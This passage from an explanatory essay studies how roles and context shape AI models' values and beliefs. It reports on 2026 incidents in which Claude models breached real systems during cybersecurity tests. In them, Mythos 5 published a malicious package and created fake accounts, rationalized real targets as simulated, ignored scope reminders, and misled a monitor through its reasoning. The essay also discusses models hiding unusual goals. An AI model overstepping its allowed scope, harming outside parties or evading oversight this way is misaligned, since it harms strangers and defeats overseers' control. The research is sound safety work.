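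Answers to value questions often depend on beliefs about facts. The template that Mazeika and colleagues used asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", so the model has to work out what each option implies. Their results show that it does. The larger models' utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of their utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by each one's chance of winning. Two copies with the same values but different forecasts would give that outcome different utilities. Stipulating the facts helps, and so does asking about final results, such as a burn, instead of events that might lead to them. But a copy may not accept the stipulation. The safety copy might still trust the customer's letter over a test it has only just heard about, so the company should ask a separate fork for its estimate after the stipulation.

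A copy's answers may have little to do with its conduct. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows an economic distinction between stated preferences, the principles a model endorses in general terms, and revealed preferences, the choices it makes in concrete situations. Several studies find a gap between what models say they prefer and what they do:

- Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 percent of the time.
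- Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the priorities of five small models from short decisions on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and again from the order of arguments in longer answers. The two sets of priorities correlated only weakly.
- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. The fitted scales predicted over 85 percent of held-back choices, yet a model could prefer an outcome without doing better work to bring it about.

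A model can keep describing itself the same way after its behavior changes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Across separate runs, the assigned character accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in the models' questionnaire answers, and differences between otherwise identical runs accounted for most of the rest. But during a long conversation, the models acted out their characters less while still describing themselves the same way. Between turns 6 and 18, self-ratings for the characters with the most severe symptoms rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while observers' ratings fell by 3.5. A sales copy could likewise keep giving a salesperson's answers after its conduct had returned to the model's default. The best check is whether a role's fitted scale predicts the decisions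 its copies make in real work when the facts are known.

A copy with different goals has a reason to hide them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. They don't conclude that current models resist such changes, but a copy that had an unusual ranking and wanted to keep it would have reason to answer like the default Assistant. Keeping forks apart wouldn't prevent this, because forks with the same weights and history can arrive at the same lie independently. The company can hide value questions in ordinary work and include trade-offs for which the acceptable answer isn't obvious. Follow-up questions may produce contradictions, as they did in some incidents in 2026, but an honest copy with unsettled preferences also contradicts itself. Elicitation that finds nothing unusual is therefore weaker evidence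 about a copy that might be hiding something than about one that has no reason to.

### No settled values, or values that context partly overrides

This instability may mean that models have no settled values to diverge. On this interpretation, a copy gives an answer because the choice is forced, and its role, the order of the options or the last document it read determines which one. The effects of neutral answers and reversed lists support this interpretation, as does the finding by Gilg and colleagues that no clear set of preferences underlies all of a model's characters.

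The other reading is that models have values and context partly overrides them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on the same ten dimensions as the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models' answers varied from one query to the next, but around a stable center that was hard to move with instructions. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than any national group of people. However, a model trained to give idealized survey answers would produce the same pattern whether or not those ideals governed its decisions.

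The results of Trhlik and colleagues suggest that each reading is right about different questions. Models rank broad outcomes consistently, placing nuclear war below debt whatever the task. Their exchange rates between outcomes are much less settled, and most shipping disputes are about exchange rates. But noise alone can't easily explain how these rates change across tasks, because all five models favored countries of the Global South more when writing a video script and countries of the Global North more when answering plainly.

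The manufacturer would see the same shipping decisions under either reading, as long as the sales role biases its copies in the same direction every time, but the remedy should differ. If the copies have no settled view of how many late orders are worth one burn, telling both of them the company's rate should be enough. If the sales copy has a view of its own, it may keep returning to that view wherever the instruction leaves the decision to its judgment.

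## Swapping and editing what a copy has seen

A copy's answers to questions about its values may not match how it behaves when doing a task, so a swapped-context test measures its behavior instead. An experimenter gives one copy the evidence, role instruction or history of another, reruns it, and checks which of these its decisions depend on.

In the shipping dispute, each copy's context has three parts. The evidence is the documents and tool output about the batch. The role instruction is the text that makes a copy the sales desk or the safety desk. The history is what the copy has already written, including its reasoning, notes and messages. With two versions of each part, there are eight possible contexts, and the two copies that disagreed had only two of them.

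The simplest test leaves out the history and pairs every role with every file. The table shows three possible results. Each cell gives the copy's estimate of the risk of a defect, obtained from a separate fork, followed by the copy's decision.

| Role | File | Conduct follows the evidence | Conduct follows the role | Role changes the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Factory summary | 0.10, ships | 0.10, ships | 0.03, ships |
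| Sales | Customer's letter | 0.40, holds | 0.40, ships | 0.14, ships |
| Safety | Factory summary | 0.10, ships | 0.10, holds | 0.25, holds |
| Safety | Customer's letter | 0.40, holds | 0.40, holds | 0.67, holds |
| *Thresholds (sales, safety)* | | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.20 |

In every column, the sales copy ships when it has the factory summary and the safety copy holds when it has the letter, so the original disagreement fits all three explanations. Swapping the files helps distinguish the explanations. If the sales copy then holds and the safety copy ships, they disagreed because of what they had read.

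If the decisions stay with the roles, the experimenter still doesn't know why, because the last two columns contain the same decisions. In one column, the role changes the threshold. The sales copy's loss from a bad batch equals its gain from a good one (a ratio of 1), while the safety copy's ratio is 12. In the other, both copies have a ratio of 4, but the sales role divides the odds of a defect by four and the safety role triples them. Both explanations lead to the same decision for any file, but the experimenter can tell them apart by comparing the copies' estimates of the risk or by giving both copies the same risk to assume.

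The history needs its own swap, because a copy that has argued for shipping all week may keep doing so whatever its role and file. Let *s*(*r*, *e*, *h*) be the share of reruns that ship with role *r*, evidence *e* and history *h*. The average effect of the history is

¼ × Σ [*s*(*r*, *e*, sales history) − *s*(*r*, *e*, safety history)],

where the sum covers the four combinations of role and evidence. The effects of role and evidence have the same form. With 100 reruns of each of the eight contexts, each effect compares 400 reruns with 400 others, so its standard error is at most about 3.5 points, half that of comparing two single contexts. An average can hide a role that matters only when the file is ambiguous, so the eight separate rates are worth reading too.

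Clean swaps are hard to make. The sales copy's messages probably quote the factory summary, so moving them into a context that should contain only the letter also brings in the summary. A copy may also notice that its supposed earlier messages don't fit its role and suspect a test. Smaller edits are easier for a copy to believe. In resampling, an experimenter reruns a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, often after changing one document, sentence or instruction.

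### Whether roles change how models read evidence

People engage in motivated reasoning when they read evidence in a way that favors a conclusion they want. Lawyers do this as part of their job, so law is a natural place to look for it in models. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models wrote as a judge, as a prosecutor, as an attorney for one side, or with no role.

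The attorneys' summaries generally included fewer of the facts in the rulings than the neutral ones did. Three people with Swiss legal training checked ten of the cases and found the same pattern. They judged all of o1's defense-attorney summaries favorable to the defense, but fewer than 20 percent of its prosecutor summaries.

The role had a much smaller effect on a finer measure. For each summary of a criminal case, Cho and colleagues took the share of facts favorable to the defense that it included and subtracted the share of unfavorable facts. The gap was 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points for summaries written in the role of a defense attorney, depending on which model did the grading, and 0.1 or 1.9 points for those written as a prosecutor. Summaries written without a role had a larger gap than either, at almost 5 points. These scores also varied a lot with the models used, so they are weak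 evidence that the role determined which facts were included.

The prompts are a bigger problem for studying belief. They told attorneys to summarize the arguments that supported their client and then the facts behind them. A copy that left out unfavorable facts was following instructions, and it may have thought the client's case just as weak as the judge did. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask a fork of each copy how strong the case really was.

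Selective summaries still matter in an organization because other copies use them as evidence. If the safety copy sees complaints only through the sales copy's summaries, the sales role can change what the safety copy believes without changing how that copy interprets what it reads. Cho and colleagues recommend checking a summary for omissions before handing it to the next step.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of motives without assigning roles, by repeating four studies of political opinion with ten models. In one study, some participants were told they would have to justify their party affiliation, which pushes people toward their party's position. Others were told they would have to justify their opinion of the policy, which is meant to encourage accuracy.

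The models didn't follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues correlated the models' average answers with people's across the conditions of each study. The models' average correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and several models declined to answer so often that they dropped out of some comparisons. Pate and colleagues call these "base" models because the main prompts gave them no persona, but they were ordinary chat models, many of them small or old.

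This doesn't show that models read evidence fairly, since a model can be biased in ways that people aren't. A model without a persona also has no party to defend, so reminding it of party loyalty should have little effect. But a copy working in sales has a target to meet and has perhaps already done a week of work. The best evidence about copies in that position comes from models that were well into a task when something went wrong.

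### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The models' prompts included a statement that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

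Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mostly to the models' false belief that real systems were part of a simulation. The company considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the models mostly had bad information and acceptable values.

Six weeks later the company withdrew that account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's statements about its beliefs to make such strong claims about what it believed.

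The company read the models' written reasoning, examined their internal activations, and resampled their responses after editing the transcripts. It also paused the transcripts at many points and asked the models questions, as if a person had interrupted the test.

All of these methods have weaknesses. An edited transcript can't fully reproduce the original environment, and a rerun may continue harmful behavior that was already in the transcript. The wording of a question affected the answers. Language models graded most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

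Anthropic was also investigating its own models. It signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluation organization, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. By early December 2026, METR had published no findings on these incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document and is based on that document alone.

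### Claude Mythos 5

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model planned and published a malicious software package in a real public repository, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems ran the package. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

To see whether the evidence justified this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs pointed to a real system. In the original run, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real after only three of its actions, or about 1 percent. It described what it saw as part of the simulation after 72 percent of its actions and didn't address the question after the other 27 percent.

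The comparison isn't entirely fair to the original copy, which had been told that it had no internet access. Suppose this made it 99 percent sure that everything was simulated. An output twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation would raise the chance that the system was real only from 1 percent to about 2, and the copy could reasonably keep talking about a simulation. But ten such outputs, if independent, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 91 percent. The outputs weren't independent, because a sufficiently elaborate simulation would produce all of them. Still, Mythos 5 saw far more than ten and never systematically tested which explanation was right.

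The model's answers to questions also changed in ways that the evidence doesn't explain. Just after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88 percent of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It later rose to about 40 percent immediately after a compaction, in which a summary replaces most of a long context. A compaction adds no new facts about the world, so this rise must have come from how the history was presented.

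The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read: 27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for ordinary answers. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but a sincere estimate shouldn't depend on who will see it.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the questioner asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it took back the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 percent when challenged.

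Even a sincere estimate of a 5 percent risk wouldn't excuse publishing the package. By the same rule that applies to shipping, publishing at that risk makes sense only if the harm of attacking real strangers is less than 19 times the benefit of progress in a test exercise. The July explanation therefore had to include unusual values as well as a false belief.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to test more directly whether belief was guiding Mythos 5's actions. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) stayed at about 45 percent. Realism cues added earlier in the transcript made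 no clear difference to its actions either.

If the model had been acting on an honest mistake, evidence against the mistake should have made it more cautious. One could reply that the cues made it think the target was more likely to be real, but not likely enough for it to stop. Its reasoning would then be sound, but its values would be at fault, because a model that writes that a target may well be real and goes ahead anyway is accepting a large risk to other people.

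When Anthropic added a single line to the preceding output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never used its original route to publish the package, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It was therefore not indifferent to harming real systems. It may have been willing to run any risk short of certainty, which would be a fault in its values. Or the line may have worked because it left nothing to reinterpret, which would mean the fault lay in how the model read the evidence. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the only evidence of how likely the model thought it was that the host was real came from what it wrote.

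Another experiment isolated the effect of the model's own history. Anthropic inserted a user message near the points where the model took harmful actions. The message restricted the model to the systems named in its task, and only the number of turns the model took between the message and the decision varied.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
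| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model had the same instruction in its context each time. Neither a false belief nor a fixed ranking of outcomes easily explains why three turns of its own activity would halve the effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. At the factory, a sales copy reminded on Monday that it must not overrule the safety desk might ignore the reminder by Tuesday, even though what it knows and what it would say it values haven't changed.

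### Readings of internal activations

Anthropic also looked for beliefs that Mythos 5 hadn't written down, using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. The model explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19 percent) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found activations resembling those for words such as "probably" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text.

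The autoencoder's descriptions can be false, and a difference of 3.4 points is small. The autoencoder also marked 4 percent of the model's reassuring answers as rationalizations, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing out a justification, so the descriptions may only reflect the text. Anthropic treats these readings as weak support for the view that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Probes, which researchers train to read a specific property such as truth or preference from activations, measure something narrower and are easier to check.

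### Two models that responded differently

After its target shut down, an internal research model (probably about as capable as Mythos 5) spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that the internet was a complete replica, but its reading of the evidence was biased. The original copy took 31 percent of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while separate copies took 66 percent of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

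Later the model attacked a system it took for another contestant's target, recognized the name of a real company, and stopped. In July, Anthropic had presented this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic reran the model from the same moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a made-up one, the model never backed off. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning by stating that the situation was real, the model backed off every time.

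So this model acted in line with its beliefs but had trouble forming those beliefs from evidence. Mythos 5 had nearly the opposite problem, since realism cues changed what it wrote but not what it did.

The research model was also willing to quit when revised instructions gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, it used the command within four turns of losing its target. It was more candid about its reasoning too, and whenever the question came up, it at least partly conceded that it had been biased. Yet when it had no way out and Anthropic showed it only clear evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone and always went looking for simulated ones. A model that can't stop has an ongoing reason to conclude that its next target is acceptable.

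Claude Opus 4.7 had confused a real company with a fictional one of nearly the same name, but it didn't think it was in a simulation. It correctly described the company as real in 89 percent of its answers. But in 75 percent, it also claimed to have authorization, usually reasoning that the organizers had arranged this with the company. Anthropic changed the facts about both whether the company was real and whether the model had authorization.

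| What Opus 4.7 saw | Reruns in which it acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23 percent only read data. Opus 4.7 therefore looks the most like a model with a mistaken belief, though the belief was about permission rather than reality. It questioned whether the company had agreed to the attack in only 1.5 percent of reruns. When asked afterward who had authorized the attack, it always conceded that nobody had. It already had the information it needed in its context but hadn't used it.

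Anthropic also kept the transcripts fixed and had other models take the next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23 percent of reruns, and Claude Opus 5 declined in all of them. Models given the same history can therefore act differently. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript, so it isn't simply the more cautious model. A model may also act differently when continuing another model's transcript than when continuing its own.

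### Edits to a model's memory of its work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5 the same month. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

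In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI with a method close to a swapped-context test. They compacted the transcript just before the attack and edited the resulting summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. This avoids some of the inconsistency of a crude swap, because the model continues from one coherent account of its past. Some copies then resumed the task in a simulated environment, and others answered direct questions about it.

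After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, the copies that resumed the task still attacked in every sample. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three, all from Anthropic.

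It is a little surprising that 16 edits failed when one line had worked in Anthropic's experiment. This may be because Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while AISI put its facts in a summary of past work. The scope reminders also had less effect as they moved further back in the context. But the tasks differed too, so this explanation is a guess.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. Careless reasoning alone should sometimes err in the other direction, so this is a good sign of motivated reading.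 The evidence would be stronger if a copy with something to gain from the maintainer being real made the opposite mistakes.

Replications like these are flawed because experimenters can't let a model attack anyone and must simulate the environment, so a model that decides it is in a simulation is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it noticed the simulation too often. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. Their belief might reflect a milder form of the same bias, or they might have had good reasons for it.

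### A belief that serves the task

The best explanation is that Mythos 5's drive to finish the task affected what it was ready to conclude. Believing that everything was simulated let it continue, and it kept that belief until it no longer could. If it had been sincerely mistaken throughout, its conduct should have changed with the evidence, and its answers shouldn't have depended on who would read them. If it had known the truth and lied, it would have learned nothing new from the line stating that the host was real, and it shouldn't have stopped.

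If that is right, Mythos 5 is a real example of values distorting beliefs, and such a copy's estimate partly reflects its priorities.

Copies of one model would share this weakness, because at least part of it comes from training. Anthropic continued training one unfinished version of Mythos 5 in two ways. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, the version that got more practice at respecting limits and accepting failure scored 2.8, while the released version scored 4.1. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause.

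The copies' shared weakness, a habit of believing whatever helps the task, would push their estimates apart. The sales copy can finish its task if the batch is sound, and the safety copy may look more useful if it isn't.

A fork that reads the evidence when nothing depends on its answer could still reveal the bias. The research model was ready to quit when it had the chance, which suggests that removing the pressure to succeed can matter. Anthropic didn't report whether the offer also changed the model's beliefs about its surroundings.

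All the copies in Anthropic's four incidents worked alone, so we don't know what another copy working alongside them would have done. The separate copies that recognized 79 percent of the outputs as real suggest that a copy with no stake in the task could be a useful check, but it matters what that copy reads. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50 percent of actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1 percent when it was included, because the talk of a simulation persuaded the monitor that the actions were permitted. Similarly, a safety copy that reads the sales copy's explanation along with the inspection data could fail to raise an objection it would have raised from the data alone.

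## Comparing the internal representations of copies

A role can shape everything a copy writes, including its stated probabilities and its answers to value questions. A company that has the model's weights can also look at activations, the numbers the model computes to choose its next word. These might show that the sales copy represents the batch as safer than the safety copy does, or that it represents an injury as less bad. In the closest experiments so far, models play historical figures and villains rather than sales and safety staff.

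### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, 8,192 of them in Llama 3.3 70B. That list is an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. If activations had only two numbers, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0, the activation (3, 1) would score 5 and the activation (1, 4) would score −2.

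To make a truth probe, a researcher runs statements known to be true or false through the model, records the activation at the end of each, and finds the *w* and *b* that best give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. The vector *w* defines a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The score rises as an activation moves in that direction and stays the same when it moves at right angles to it.

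Unmodified copies compute their activations with the same weights. The 500th number at layer 30, for example, comes from the same calculation in the sales copy and the safety copy, so one probe can score both. If the same sentence gets different scores in the two copies, the difference must come from their contexts, because the model randomly samples the next word only after computing its activations.

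A shared scale may not measure truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The probe had apparently learned to recognize the answer that suited the conversation, which is normally the true one. For later experiments, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the probe would have to find something more stable.

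Irrelevant text can also move the scores. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that truth probes often respond to context that has no bearing on whether a statement is true. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context usually changes these representations more than random context does, but random context changes them too. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe that scored 0.77 to 0.83 on a model's original activations scored 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers adapted the model through its prompt. Padding of the same length lowered its scores similarly. A company comparing its two desks therefore needs a third copy whose context is just as long but unrelated to the batch.

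### Why fine-tuned copies are harder to compare

The truth direction in a fine-tuned sales copy may differ from the one in the safety copy. If it does, an old probe might give the sales copy a low score because the copy has stopped believing a statement, or only because the probe is measuring the wrong direction.

A probe can still work after the direction it was trained to detect has rotated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognize harmful requests in four models and applied them unchanged to two further-trained versions of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe request above a random safe one) changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Two directions 30 degrees apart are still similar (their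 cosine is 0.87), and some of the rotation was into directions along which the requests barely differed.

For the same reason, the angle between two probes can mislead. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on different kinds of statement in one model and asked how well the angle between two probes predicted whether one would work on the other's statements. The ordinary cosine explained 56 percent of the variation. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations actually vary explained 98 percent. It is

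cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations.

Some fine-tuning does make probes less reliable. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents meant to give it a hidden habit, such as promoting itself. A probe from the original model had an AUC of 0.84 (0.5 is chance) at telling real things from fictional ones, but averaged only 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC fell by only 0.02, so a company can't assume either result will apply to its own model.

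The fine-tuned Qwen models had also changed in ways unrelated to the habit. They gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. Their preferences also became less definite, as the average chance of choosing the preferred item in a pair fell from about 83 to 67 percent on the fitted utility scales. A fine-tuned sales copy might therefore disagree with the safety desk because it has become less definite about everything, not because it has acquired a salesperson's beliefs or values.

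Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training the model before it had learned to be an assistant, then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. With this method, the old probe's AUC averaged 0.75. Moving a probe to an entirely different model is even harder. Alpman (2026) found in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that lining up two models' activations more closely doesn't necessarily make a probe transfer better.

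### What playing a character does to represented truth

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that an invisible aether carries light waves. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such a model also represents the claim as true. They used 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared 120 falsehoods the character would have believed with 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false, so if the model's internal representations shift toward "true" only for the first set, role-playing hasn't simply made the model represent falsehoods in general as true.

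They trained their truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then rescaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

They also ran two behavioral tests. In one, after the model had asserted a falsehood, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on whether the falsehood was true.

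The table shows the results on Llama 3.3 70B for three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Character training, which was more thorough, taught the model to prefer answers that fitted a written description of the character's worldview, then trained it on descriptions of itself as that character. The third kind used bad medical advice and produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data behaves badly in a broad range of situations.

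| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true. When challenged, the fine-tuned models often withdrew their claims while staying in character. When challenged on true statements that their characters would have accepted, they defended those statements 65 percent of the time, so they weren't giving in to every challenge.

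The rest of the table needs more caution, because the three shifts don't measure quite the same thing. The 0.05 is how far the character's falsehoods moved, while the 0.124 is how much further they moved than the matched falsehoods. The 0.124 comes from layer 30, and in a separate check, Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe did no better than chance on chat-format statements at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, where the probe worked well, this difference was 0.201 for character training, while persona fine-tuning showed no such gap.

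The 0.28 is the average shift for the two categories that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average across all 13 categories was only about 0.11. Some statements mix fact with approval, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, so a higher score might reflect approval rather than belief. But approval can't easily explain the 0.16 shift for conspiracy theories, which are mostly plain factual claims. Ordinary errors, such as naming the wrong capital city, shifted by 0.01.

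The misaligned model defended false claims in every category, including ordinary errors whose truth scores had barely moved. It may simply have become more likely to defend any claim, which makes its behavior less informative. In the persona fine-tuned models, behavior partly matched the probe. These models defended about 7 percent of statements whose truth score was one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those whose score was one standard deviation above it.

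### What a prompt alone does

The company's two copies share the same weights but have different instructions, so the prompting results are the most relevant to the company. A prompt describing the character made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the character's identity in every test. At layer 56, it also widened the gap between the character's falsehoods and the matched falsehoods by 0.86 in the probe's raw units, which can't be compared with the 0.05 in the table. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this as a small selective shift because the character's falsehoods stayed close to the other falsehoods and never moved into the region of true statements.

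Every method tested on Qwen 3 8B was scored on the same scale. Prompting widened the gap by 0.033 of the distance from false to true, and the effect was positive for only nine of the 15 characters. If the sales role had no larger effect than this, it would hardly change the copy's representation of the risk.

### Measuring with a rotated truth direction

Emergent misalignment rotated Llama's truth direction by roughly 55 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the directions before and after training. In the two Qwen models, the angles were about 61 and 70 degrees.

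Sturgeon and colleagues dealt with this by training a new probe on each fine-tuned model and rescaling its scores. Suppose the original model's probe gives false statements an average score of −4 and true ones an average of +4, and a disputed statement scores −2. That statement is a quarter of the way from the false average to the true average. If the fine-tuned model's probe has averages of −1 and +3 and scores the statement at 0, the statement is still a quarter of the way between them. The raw score rose by two points, but the model's view of the statement relative to other statements hasn't changed.

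A new probe could still create a shift by picking up something other than truth. To check for this, they also scored the misaligned Llama model with the original probe and scale. The shift for denials of atrocities was 0.48, compared with 0.29 under the new probe, so the new probe hadn't created it.

Character training rotated the truth direction even further, with an average cosine of 0.40, and the size of the shift depends heavily on the method.

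| How they scored character training (Llama, layer 56) | Shift relative to matched falsehoods |
|---|---|
| Original probe, original scale | 0.04 |
| New probe, new scale | 0.20 |
| Original probe direction, new scale | 0.39 |

All three figures are positive, so the characters' false beliefs probably strengthened somewhat. But the largest figure is about ten times the smallest. A company that fine-tunes a copy of the model for sales and reports only one of these figures could easily conclude that training changed the copy's beliefs a lot or hardly at all, depending on which figure it chose.

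### How researchers found a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues found their preference vector in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They fitted utilities to each model's pairwise choices among 6,000 tasks, which included ordinary requests, math problems and harmful requests. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. The probe's weights are the preference vector. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

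A probe might predict a model's choices by recognizing topics. If a model tends to choose mathematics, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore left out one topic at a time during training, and the correlations stayed above 0.83. They also trained a comparison probe on a separate system that only summarizes text, and that probe did worse.

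They then changed what the model preferred. For 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, they gave Gemma a response that carried out the request and read the probe at the end of the response. When Gemma was the ordinary Assistant, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 points below the harmless ones. When a prompt told it to play Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, the harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. The text-only probe's scores moved in the same direction, but the harmful tasks still scored lower. The gap also shrank without reversing on Qwen, and on Gemma when they read its activations at the end of the user's message.

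Milder instructions also changed the scores. After being told "you adore cheese", both models rated tasks about cheese more highly, and across many such instructions the changes in score had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in choices. When Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give Gemma an interest, the probe picked out the matching task from 50 candidates in 36 of 40 comparisons.

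### Predicting and steering other characters

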